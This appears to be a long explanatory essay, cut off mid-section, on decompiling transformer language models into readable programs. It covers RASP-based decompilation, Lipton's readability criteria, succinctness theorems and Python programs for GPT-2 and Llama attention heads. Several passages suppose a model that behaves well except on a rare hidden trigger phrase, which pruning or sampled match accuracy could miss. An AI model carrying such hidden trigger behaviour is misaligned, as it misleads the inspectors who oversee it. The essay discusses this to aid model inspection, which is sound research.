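# Whether a program decompiled from a frontier AI model would be readable by humans

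## What it means to decompile a model, and what counts as readable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Engineers write a procedure for training the model, but they don't write the rules for prediction themselves. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions are good, and these weights then determine what the model computes. Decompiling a model means translating its weights into a program in a symbolic language, such as Python, that behaves as the model does. If the result were readable, people could inspect it before relying on it.

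The word "decompile" comes from ordinary software, where a decompiler turns the binary that a processor runs back into something like source code. Researchers often use the comparison in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) liken their work to reverse-engineering complicated binaries. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, co-author Chris Olah notes that programmers go from a design to source code to a binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to weights. A decompiler for ordinary software therefore recovers a text that somebody once wrote and understood, but a neural network may have no such text to recover.

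### What a transformer computes

Nearly every large language model today is a transformer, a type of network that works through a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its weights are public and its smallest version has only about 124 million of them.

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a rare name like "nicholas" might be split into "nich", "o" and "las". An embedding matrix replaces each token with a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. These lists pass through a stack of blocks (twelve in this model), and each block computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. It carries results from earlier blocks to later ones but does no computing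 of its own. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the list at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each block contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$, a head's output at position $i$ is

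$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big),$$

leaving out a fixed rescaling of the scores. The four matrices $W$ consist of weights, and softmax is a function that turns a row of scores into positive proportions that sum to one. The proportions $A_{ij}$ settle which earlier positions the head copies from, and $W_O W_V$ settles what it copies. The MLP handles each position on its own, so only attention lets one word affect the processing of another, as the formal account in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes explicit. An MLP multiplies the list by a matrix, bends each of the resulting numbers (its neurons) with a fixed curve, and multiplies by a second matrix. It usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. In the smallest GPT-2 that makes 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights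 per MLP, twice what the attention heads in the same block use. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them.

A transformer with all its blocks removed is easy to read. Only the embedding and unembedding matrices remain, and their product is a table that gives, for each token, a score for every possible next token. Training fills the table with simple statistics of word pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack", and anyone can look up an entry. But with GPT-2's dimensions, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, more than thirty times the roughly 77 million weights in the two matrices. Elhage and colleagues expect that, in general, the form of a computation that is easiest to understand is probably not the one that runs most efficiently.

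A reader can learn almost nothing from a printout of a model's weights, partly because the numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and a single weight means little without knowing that choice. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with different weights and (setting aside a normalisation step) the same outputs. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Max Tegmark's group at MIT, makes the same point about another type of network. Training starts from random numbers, so it ends at a random member of a large family of equivalent networks, and the weights look random even when the algorithm is simple.

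The other difficulty is that a network has no named variables. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares weights to the instructions in a binary, and activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) to the contents of memory. A line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, and so is a weight that connects two unexplained activations. The nearest thing a network has to a variable is a feature, a direction or pattern in its activity that represents something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described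 itself as the bridge. Features like this do not correspond neatly to neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so whoever decompiles a model has to find its variables before naming them.

### GPT-2 in 3,000 bytes of C

In a sense, a short, exact program for GPT-2 already exists. Nicholas Carlini's *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (2023) presents one that needs no outside libraries. Matrix arithmetic takes up about 1,000 of the bytes, the transformer itself takes 600, and most of the rest handles tokens and reads files. One of those files contains the weights as a flat sequence of 32-bit numbers. For the smallest GPT-2, the weights take up about 500 megabytes, more than 150,000 times the size of the program.

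Carlini compressed his code until it was nearly illegible, but a more readable version would explain little more about the model. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) does the same job in tidy Python and loads the same weights. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits both the training and the running of a small GPT into 200 lines, and he says that everything else is efficiency. A reader could understand all of this code and still not know why GPT-2 continues a given sentence as it does, because that depends on the weights. Carlini's program runs every size of GPT-2, from 12 blocks to 48, with only a change of weights file, and if that file held random numbers, the program would run just as smoothly and print gibberish.

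Carlini calls the program a demonstration of how simple neural networks are, and adds that nothing is missing "except for the actual model weights", which are a very large exception. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had already distinguished the code from the weights in networks that recognise objects in pictures. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network, while everything it has learned about objects is in millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

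Any count of a decompiled program's length has to include its constants. Otherwise decompilation is trivial, since a Python file containing sixty lines of code and 124 million pasted numbers would reproduce the model exactly and count as only sixty lines long. Rewriting the numbers as a few million if-statements would not necessarily help, because this only moves the information from a table into the code.

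### Translating, imitating and asking

People speak of "extracting a program" from a model when they mean quite different undertakings, and only one of them is decompilation.

Decompilation starts from the weights and the activity inside the network. *Opening the AI Black Box* trained recurrent networks, which go through a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next, on 62 tasks with short lists of bits or integers. For each task, it searched for the smallest network that made no errors. Its decompilation method, MIPS, rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters or onto a regular grid. If they do, MIPS treats them as bits or whole numbers, searches for the shortest formulas that lead from one state to the next, and puts those formulas into a Python template. This worked on 32 of the 62 tasks. One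 of the resulting programs was the ripple-carry adder, which adds two numbers digit by digit and carries. Some of the failures came from networks that kept information in continuous quantities, so there were no whole numbers to find. That is a bad sign for language models, whose activations are continuous throughout.

Programming by example searches for a program that reproduces a given set of input-output pairs. Applied to a trained model, it ignores the network's internals and produces an imitation. The natural score for an imitation is its match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. A program can reach 99.9% and still lack what an inspector most wants to find. For example, a model might behave well except when a certain rare phrase appears in its input. If the phrase is missing from the examples, the fitted program will have no rule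 for it, and if the phrase is also missing from the tests, nobody will notice. A faithful program computes the network's outputs in the same way the network does, to a stated degree of accuracy. Showing that a program is faithful requires evidence from inside the network.

Finally, one can ask a language model to write the program directly. For comparison, the MIPS paper gave GPT-4 Turbo an input list and an output list from each task and asked for a formula and then a Python program. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the 62 tasks within three attempts, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. Today's models write far better code than GPT-4 Turbo did, but such programs describe the task and give no information about the model that wrote them. A model asked for a function that adds two numbers will write a correct one regardless of how its own weights do addition.

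### Reading a part and reading the whole

Whether a faithful translation counts as readable depends on what a reader should be able to do with it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton proposed distinctions that researchers still use. He calls a model simulatable if a person can, in reasonable time, start with the input and parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

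GPT-2 fails the test of simulation by a wide margin. Its smallest version needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each new token, so a person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about four years per token. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the range of disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

He also points out that a model can be large even if a single run of it is short. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A full tree with twenty levels of questions has more than a million possible endpoints, but each run asks only twenty questions. A reader could check the path for one patient in a few minutes but could never get through the whole tree.

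Even in a decomposable program, a line that looks clear can mislead a reader who takes it alone. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu risk from vaccination and other factors. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Each weight has a plain label, but the reader can't interpret it without knowing what else is in the model.

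A further criterion is algorithmic transparency, which in Lipton's paper meant that the training method could be proved to arrive at a unique solution. Later authors changed its meaning, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model gets from input to output. This standard is too weak to be useful here, because Carlini's C program, which shows every step, arguably makes GPT-2 transparent already.

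A decompiled program can be readable at two levels. It is locally readable if a person can understand any one line, part or run of it. It is globally readable if a person or team can understand the whole program well enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Global readability is less demanding than Lipton's simulation in that a team can divide the work and take months over it. It is more demanding in that it requires predicting behaviour without stepping through the calculation, the way a programmer who understands a sorting routine can say what it will do with a list that nobody has tried. An inspector who wants to rule out a whole class of behaviour needs global readability, which a program may lack even if each of its million lines is clear.

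Translating a model into rules or Python guarantees neither grade. Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be understandable by design, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

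Researchers disagree about whether a program decompiled from a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, would be readable in either sense. Some hope that extraction would turn an opaque network into software that people can inspect and trust. The MIPS paper suggests this could happen if its approach scales, and Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed going further, to code that comes with a proof of its safety. Sceptics argue that the extracted program would be as opaque as the weights, an objection that Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have raised against attempts to reverse-engineer large models.

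Olah offers a hopeful reply to the concern about size: a compiled operating system is also enormous, and reverse engineers often do come to understand such things eventually. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to be more sceptical about language models. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but Go needs so many that nobody knows the number, and the rules left out of any short list of the best ones still matter a great deal. They argue that much of what people know is like Go in this respect. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, there is a famous song about red ones, and no principle generates these facts. They expect any system with human-like competence to be hard or impossible to compress for the same reason, though they allow that someone may yet find a way to understand one.

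Their argument is stronger about length than about readability, because a telephone directory is long and incompressible, yet anyone can use it. If most of a decompiled model were a table of facts about balloons and bridges, its length would be only a nuisance. The Go example is more worrying because most of the program consists of special-case rules. Each rule covers few inputs and follows from no other rule, and together they decide what the program does.

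## Small transformers turned into programs: from sixteen million lines to three

Transformers trained on one simple task, such as sorting a list, are a good place to look for short programs. A general rule covers the whole task, so the network doesn't need to store special cases, though training may not find that rule. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method for decompiling such models. In one case, the method reduced an exact translation of 16,201,616 lines to a three-line program.

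Even the largest models have only four blocks and 256 numbers at each position. That is roughly three million weights, about a fortieth as many as the smallest GPT-2. But they are ordinary GPT-2-type transformers, trained in the usual way with no pressure to be readable.

### A language shaped like a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once. Its `select` operation specifies which positions each position reads from, and its `aggregate` operation averages the values there. Element-wise operations apply one function to every position separately. A `select` and an `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head, and an element-wise operation corresponds to an MLP. For example, a program can match every letter in a string with the letter before it by selecting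 the position immediately to the left and aggregating the token there.

RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a compiler can turn a RASP program into weights. Lindner and colleagues built one, called Tracr, in 2023. Turning weights into a program is harder, because training produces messier weights than a compiler does. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoided this difficulty by changing the network. In its Transformer Programs, each attention head attends to one position at a time, reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to its own slot. After training, a fixed procedure converts the network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

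This makes the programs faithful, but not necessarily readable. One program, which sorts sequences of at most eight tokens, is about 300 lines long, not counting its final table of weights, and it uses a collection of heuristics instead of a sorting algorithm. Friedman and colleagues concede that their programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and they suggest reading the larger ones as collections of separate functions. The restrictions also reduce accuracy. Standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap was over 50% in the hardest setting.

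### One variable for every path

Huang and colleagues adapt the language to the network without changing the network. Their dialect, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), uses the same softmax-weighted averages as an attention head, while older dialects mostly make yes-or-no selections. It also has a `project` operation, which turns a variable into scores for the next token.

Every D-RASP program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1. If the vocabulary has 150 tokens, then `token` is a list of 150 numbers at each position, with the 1 in the slot for whichever token is there. A `select` uses a matrix $A$ to compare a variable $v_q$ at the current position $i$ with a variable $v_k$ at an earlier position $s$:

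$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s).$$

When both variables are `token`, the zeros drop out and the formula picks a single entry of $A$, which is the strength with which one particular token attends to another. The matrix is therefore a table whose rows and columns have names, unlike the weight matrices of the original network, which depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The method finds variables that a person can name by expressing everything in terms of tokens and positions.

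To do so, it has to undo the additions inside the network. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, $E\,\texttt{token} + P\,\texttt{pos}$. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying two such sums, which gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes its own `select` line. The head's output likewise splits into an averaged copy of `token` and an averaged copy of `pos`. A model with one block and one head becomes a 13-line program: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation for the MLP, five projections, and a final softmax over the summed scores.

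The program's length becomes a problem from the second block, where each head makes a new copy of every existing variable. This creates one variable for each path that information can take through the network. For example, a variable might hold the tokens that one head gathered in the first block and another head passed on in the third. With four heads per block, the number of variables grows fivefold at each block, then doubles when the method splits the MLP into a separate function of each variable. Two variables become 20 after one block, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables, since any variable may interact with any other. In the fourth block, 2,000 variables and four heads give 16 million comparisons, which make up nearly all of the program's 16,201,616 lines. A one-block model with four heads needs 56 lines.

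The paper's formula for these counts gives about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines for the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve heads in each of twelve blocks. Carlini's short C program computes the same function from the same weights, so the count doesn't mean that GPT-2 is that complicated. His program keeps the residual stream as a running sum, which is compact but has no labels. The exact D-RASP program writes out every path separately, which gives it labelled variables but also makes it very long. Huang and colleagues accept that the exact program grows exponentially with depth and rely on the next step to shrink it.

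They also assume that a fixed linear operation can replace layer norm, the step in a transformer that rescales the numbers at each position according to how spread out they are. The translation is exact only if this holds. Other researchers have fine-tuned pretrained language models, up to the largest GPT-2, to use such a replacement with little loss in performance. When decompilation failed on the small models, it was usually at the layer norm replacement.

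### Pruning sixteen million lines

Most paths in a trained network contribute little to its output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to every connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal on that connection with a constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates and the constants together to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. Changing the balance between these two aims produces programs that range from long and accurate to short and less accurate.

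The method never writes out all sixteen million lines. It first removes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then expands what is left into paths and prunes those, and only then moves on to the separate comparisons within each attention head.

The surviving lines still contain matrices and functions taken from the network. The method tries to replace each one with an entry from a small library, such as a matrix that matches equal tokens (written `k==q`) or a function that keeps only the largest number in a list. It makes the replacement if the program's output still matches the model's often enough. If no entry fits a matrix, the method moves the matrix's values towards zeros and whole numbers to make the pattern easier to see.

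The researchers measure agreement between the program and the model by match accuracy. On a task with a long answer, the program must predict the same token as the model at every position of the answer, or the whole input counts as a mismatch. They call a decompilation successful if some program reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. They then take the shortest program that reaches it.

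### Reading an extracted program

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent character in a string. The models with 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both learned it, and pruning gave equivalent programs for the two. With the notation lightly simplified, the program is:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(select=all, value=token)
2. logits = project(a1, inp==out)
3. prediction = softmax(logits)
```

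Suppose the input is `b a b c b a`, with a marker at the start and another at the end to prompt the answer. Line 1 has no selection rule, so at the final position it averages `token` over all eight symbols. Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the result works as a count of each token. Here `a1` contains 3/8 for b, 2/8 for a, and 1/8 each for c and the two markers. Line 2 bases each token's score on its share. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the answer is b.

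Anyone who has read these lines can predict what the program will do with untried strings. For example, shuffling the characters won't change the answer, and neither will repeating the whole string several times, except that the markers' shares shrink. The program is globally readable in the full sense, and so is a slightly longer one that copies a list with no repeated numbers.

Suppose the list is `14 23 6 9`, and the model has already written `14 23` after the separator. The program first labels each position with the token before it, so the 6 in the original list is labelled `23`. The current token is 23, so the program looks for a position labelled `23`, finds the 6 and copies it. This two-step pattern is an induction head, which researchers had already found in real language models. The program also shows why the list must not contain repeats. If 23 appeared twice, two positions would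 have the same label, and the program could not determine which token to copy.

The sorting program takes more work to read. Its `select` matrix has a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, so it contains more than 22,500 entries, and no library matrix could replace it. A heatmap of the matrix clearly shows that each number attends most strongly to the numbers just above it. If the current number is 9 and the list also contains 4, 10 and 15, the program picks 10. An element-wise function then sharpens the choice and outputs an end marker if no larger number is left.

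No library function matched this last step either, so Huang and colleagues inferred what it does by comparing inputs and outputs on twelve examples. Their explanation is plausible, but it generalises from them to a function of more than 150 numbers, so it is much weaker than an explanation based on reading the rule in the code.

This kind of leftover is common. Across all the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and only 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps or sample inputs. By the standard set out earlier, the matrices also count toward a program's length, so "three lines" fairly describes the counting program but would be misleading for the sorting program.

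Heatmaps work in these cases partly because the tokens are numbers, which have a natural order. A rule like "slightly larger" shows up as a band next to the diagonal. Words have no such order, so the rows of a token-by-token table for GPT-2 could come in any sequence, and a reader might see no pattern even with every token labeled.

### Which models came apart

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected the models that generalised to the longer inputs to decompile, and the others not to. Earlier theoretical work had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If a model generalises because it has learned such a program, it should be possible to extract that program.

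The results on the algorithmic tasks fit the conjecture exactly. The models for eight tasks kept working on longer inputs, and all eight were successfully decompiled. The models for the other three tasks (copying strings with repeats, telling whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition) failed on longer inputs and were not successfully decompiled. The failure on addition is weak evidence about transformers' algorithms, because that model got only half of its answers right even on short inputs and may not have learned an algorithm at all.

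The researchers also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each language, a model has to list every symbol that could legally come next. Models generalised on 14 of the languages, and the method decompiled the models for nine of those. It decompiled none of the three that did not generalise. One of the nine successes is trivial, because the language contains only strings of 1s and the same symbols are legal at every step.

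The five failures among the generalising models are more informative, because they show that perfect test results don't guarantee a readable program. All five models were perfect at every tested length, even on inputs three times longer than those in training, but none could work without its original layer norm. One of them had learned the rule for brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths two, four and twelve did decompile, and the program for depth four is only four lines long. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, using the start marker, which appears once, as its unit of measurement. A very similar algorithm presumably exists for depth three, but the trained model either doesn't use it or uses it in a form that the method can't translate.

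Relaxing the matching requirement doesn't help much either. Six models were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. When the researchers required a program to match only on the short inputs, three of the six decompiled. For the other three, removing the original layer norm still brought the match close to zero. These three had learned the task within the range of their training data, but in a way that the method could not express simply. Language models may well contain many such mechanisms, since nobody trains them to follow a rule beyond the range of text they have seen.

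The headline figures also describe the best model for each task. When Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random starting weights, 56 of the 80 decompiled. On the task of finding the most frequent character, all ten decompiled to the same program. On a task of counting from one number to another, only one decompiled, and it was the only one that generalised. Decompilation and generalisation were less closely linked than in the main results. On one task, two models decompiled although none of the ten generalised, and on another, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled.

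Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on how long it was trained. One checkpoint of the copying model, saved shortly before the end of training, was already 99.9% accurate on short inputs, but only the finished model could be decompiled. The readable algorithm, or at least the form of it that the method can extract, appeared only in the last stretch of training.

### What a 90% match leaves out

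After all the simplifications, the programs average a 95% match, somewhat above the threshold. But the mismatches aren't necessarily random.

Leaving ties aside, the three-line counting program always gives the right answer, but the one-block model it came from gets 1.6% of strings of 101 to 150 characters wrong. The program therefore disagrees with the model wherever the model makes a mistake, and someone who used it to find out when the model fails would conclude that the model never does. The method replaces a slightly irregular matrix with a perfect one from the library, which improves the program but makes it a less accurate description of the model. It also removes the irregularities, which could be the most important part for an inspector.

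The researchers also measured the match on randomly generated inputs, which would almost certainly miss a rare trigger like the phrase in the earlier example. Pruning adds to the problem, because a procedure that rewards short programs would tend to delete the code that responds to the trigger. As far as anyone knows, none of these models has a hidden rule of this kind.

Parts of the pruned program imitate the network's outputs instead of translating its weights, which raises a concern about faithfulness. The method uses training to fit constants, a replacement for layer norm and sometimes new functions that replace a shared MLP. But for 17 of 21 models, every sufficiently accurate pruning run found a set of connections that either contained the published one or was contained in it. If the mechanisms were artifacts of training, different runs would probably produce different ones, so this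 consistency makes the concern less serious.

The *Decompiling Transformers* project page, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, has each program at several levels of pruning, so a reader can see how much worse the program matches the model as lines are removed. Almost all of the counting program's sixteen million lines could be removed without hurting the match. For many of the models that didn't generalise, pruning removed few connections before the match collapsed, even with the original layer norm kept.

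### From one task to a language model

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to a pretrained language model. They don't expect a whole one to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, including grammar and knowledge of the world as well as anything resembling an algorithm. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons. A method for finding a few important paths works only if the behaviour depends on just a few.

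They do think that language models might contain readable sub-programs for individual tasks. Their evidence is the induction head, which exists in real language models and has the same structure as the program for copying a list without repeats. This is a good reason to look for more, but one example doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour such programs would cover, or how they would interact with the rest of the model.

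Variables may also get harder to name as models get larger. D-RASP labels its variables by tracing them back to tokens and positions, but it can't trace them through an MLP that matches no library function. If the output of one MLP goes through an attention head and into another MLP, the program could end up with a variable that has only the network's own unlabelled coordinates. Huang and colleagues never saw this happen in their decompiled programs, but those came from models with at most four blocks. It seems likely to be routine in a model with dozens of blocks that all contribute. Modern language models also encode positions differently from GPT-2, so the translation would need some changes.

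### Transformers with no short translation

Better pruning might overcome some of these obstacles, but for some transformers, no method could produce a short program in certain languages. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove this for two standard ways of describing sets of strings in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

Linear temporal logic describes a string with statements about the order of its symbols, such as "every b comes directly after an a". A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The transformers in the proof give a yes-or-no answer for each string, and each attention head takes its value from exactly one position instead of a weighted average over positions.

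The proof relies on counting. In a string of numbered blocks, such as `0000a#0001b#0010c#` and so on up to `1111`, a transformer can check that each number is one more than the last by having each `#` look back at the previous `#` and comparing a few bits. With $n$-bit numbers, the size of the transformer grows only polynomially in $n$, but the shortest string that passes has $2^n$ blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange many such rows one after another and have each block also look back at the most recent block with the same number, which is its neighbour in the row above. This lets the transformer check each step of a machine that counts through every value its $2^n$ memory cells can hold. The shortest string the transformer accepts is then at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols long, which is over four billion for $n = 5$ and a number with 309 digits for $n = 10$.

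If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. An automaton for this language therefore needs at least about $2^{2^n}$ states, which makes it doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The shortest string accepted by a temporal logic formula is at most exponentially longer than the formula, so a formula for this language must be exponentially larger than the transformer. The same paper shows that every transformer of this kind has an equivalent temporal logic formula that is at most exponentially larger.

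Bergsträßer and colleagues' worst-case theorem rules out a translator into temporal logic or automata that guarantees a short result for every transformer of the kind they studied. Any hope of a short translation therefore has to rest on something particular to the model, such as the way it was trained. The theorem doesn't establish what a typical trained transformer is like. Its examples were constructed by hand, and the paper leaves open whether training could produce transformers this compact. It also leaves ordinary softmax attention to future work. The small models that decompiled to three or four lines don't have this problem.

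The result also depends on the target language. The proof includes a program for the same strings in Boolean RASP, a dialect in which every variable is true or false. The program is short, and a person can read it without much trouble. Its five parts have distinct jobs, such as checking the format or checking the counter. So a transformer with no short formula or automaton can still be readable if another language suits it better.

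Yet even that program has properties that are very hard to establish. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Boolean RASP program or one of these transformers accepts any string at all is complete for the complexity class EXPSPACE. Under standard assumptions, every general method needs time that grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. Deciding whether two of the transformers accept exactly the same strings is equally hard. An exact check that a transformer and its translation always agree would face the same difficulty. Match accuracy avoids it because it is measured only on a sample, but it therefore proves much less.

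Checking can be hard in the worst case and still be easy in many others. The hardness proof needs transformers that can maintain enormous counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't, because these might be easier to verify. For the three-line counting program, a person can prove with a pencil in a few minutes that the order of the characters never matters.

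## Attention heads in pretrained models rewritten as Python

Huang and colleagues translated whole models and then pruned the result, which would not work for GPT-2 without a much better way to prune. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) take ordinary language models one attention head at a time and look for a short Python function that attends to the same words as the head. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models: the smallest GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama-3B (about 3 billion) and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

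### From attention patterns to code

When a head processes a text of $n$ tokens, its attention proportions $A_{ij}$ form an $n \times n$ table in which row $i$ shows how position $i$ divides its attention among the tokens. Hayes and colleagues record these tables for texts from TinyStories, a collection of simply worded short stories. They keep only the largest 2.5% of the entries, list them as pairs of tokens with their weights, and put the list into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, which then writes a Python function that takes the text and returns a complete table.

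An earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, has three examples of such functions. The core of the simplest one, with the notation shortened, is:

```
for i in range(1, n - 1):
    A[i, i + 1] = 1
A[0, 0] = A[n - 1, 0] = 1
```

In one attention head, the first and last tokens attend to the first token, and every other token attends to the next one. Only a bidirectional model like BERT can have a head like this. In GPT-2 and the Llama models, tokens can't attend to later tokens.

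To score a program, the researchers compare its table $\hat A$ with the head's real table $A$ by intersection over union:

$$\operatorname{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Suppose in "the sleepy dog" the head's attention from "dog" is 0.7 to "the", 0.2 to "sleepy" and 0.1 to "dog", while the program puts all of it on "the". The smaller of the two values for each word add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the score for this row is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, although the program put 70% of the attention in the right place. If the rows of both tables sum to one and the program puts a share $p$ of the attention in the right place, the score is $p/(2-p)$, so a score of 79% corresponds to about 88% of the attention.

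A program that doesn't run scores zero. The researchers show Claude the texts on which the top candidate did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns side by side, and ask for a revision. They do this only once and keep whichever version does better on held-out texts. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150 in total, or roughly nine cents for each program in the final set.

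The final step is to try every program on every head and assign each head the one that scores highest, even if it was written for a different head. The set for TinyLlama contains 704 programs, one written for each of its heads.

### What the overlap scores hide

With these best-fitting programs, the average score is 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT scores lower, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions is more complicated. They attribute the rise from GPT-2 to Llama-3B to specialisation, since each head can have a narrower role in a model with more heads.

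The rise would be encouraging for anyone hoping to decompile larger models, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only three models, which differ in training data and design as well as size. The paper is also inconsistent about the scores. Its abstract gives a median of 70% at best, and an appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate compared with the close matches in GPT-2.

Many of the high scores also come from heads that seem to do very little. A head's attention proportions must sum to one, so even a head with no useful function has to attend to something, and in many models it attends to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads are best matched by programs that attend mostly to the first token, especially in the early layers. Programs based on grammar are more common in the middle layers.

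The programs easily beat the paper's three baselines, which put all of a token's attention on one random token, put every token's attention on the same random token, or spread it evenly. The paper has no baseline that consistently puts attention on the first token. Such a baseline is a single line of code and may already match many heads quite well, so including it would have shown how much the other programs add.

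Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. A program can miss the occasional behaviour and still score well. Suppose a head attends to the first token in 95 rows out of 100 and to the name of the person speaking in the other five. If a program always picks the first token, the smaller values sum to 95 and the larger ones to 105. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a score of about 90%, even though the program misses the only useful thing the head does. This is a milder form of the rare trigger problem, because the behaviour may well appear in the test texts, but missing it lowers the score only slightly.

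### Running the model with programs in place of heads

A better test is to put the programs into the model. During a run, Hayes and colleagues replace a head's attention table with the program's and let the rest of the network run as usual. They replace more heads in turn, starting with the heads whose programs score best.

They measure the damage by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by 16% in the best case, which would take a model from 10 to 11.6. Replacing the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

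The comparison with wrong programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting a head also does much less damage than giving it the wrong program. A misdirected head probably does more harm because it still passes information from the wrong tokens to the rest of the network. Deletion is therefore the more useful comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested, which is the paper's best evidence that they capture something the models use. In TinyLlama, replacing roughly the first quarter of the heads with programs had the same effect as deleting them. Hayes and colleagues think these heads are mostly attention sinks that contribute little to the model.

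The results on question answering have the same weakness. The researchers tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics and social situations, and found no significant loss with 30–40% of the heads replaced. But GPT-2 did nearly as well with the same heads deleted, up to about half of them, and so did TinyLlama up to about a third. So the scores can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the method almost completely captures what those heads do. Some models improved slightly after the first few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues say may be the effect of removing heads.

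Replacement also becomes harder further down the list, and no model came close to running on programs alone. A substantial fraction of the heads score below 40%, and the researchers attribute most of the decline at high levels of replacement to these poor fits.

### Code written for another head

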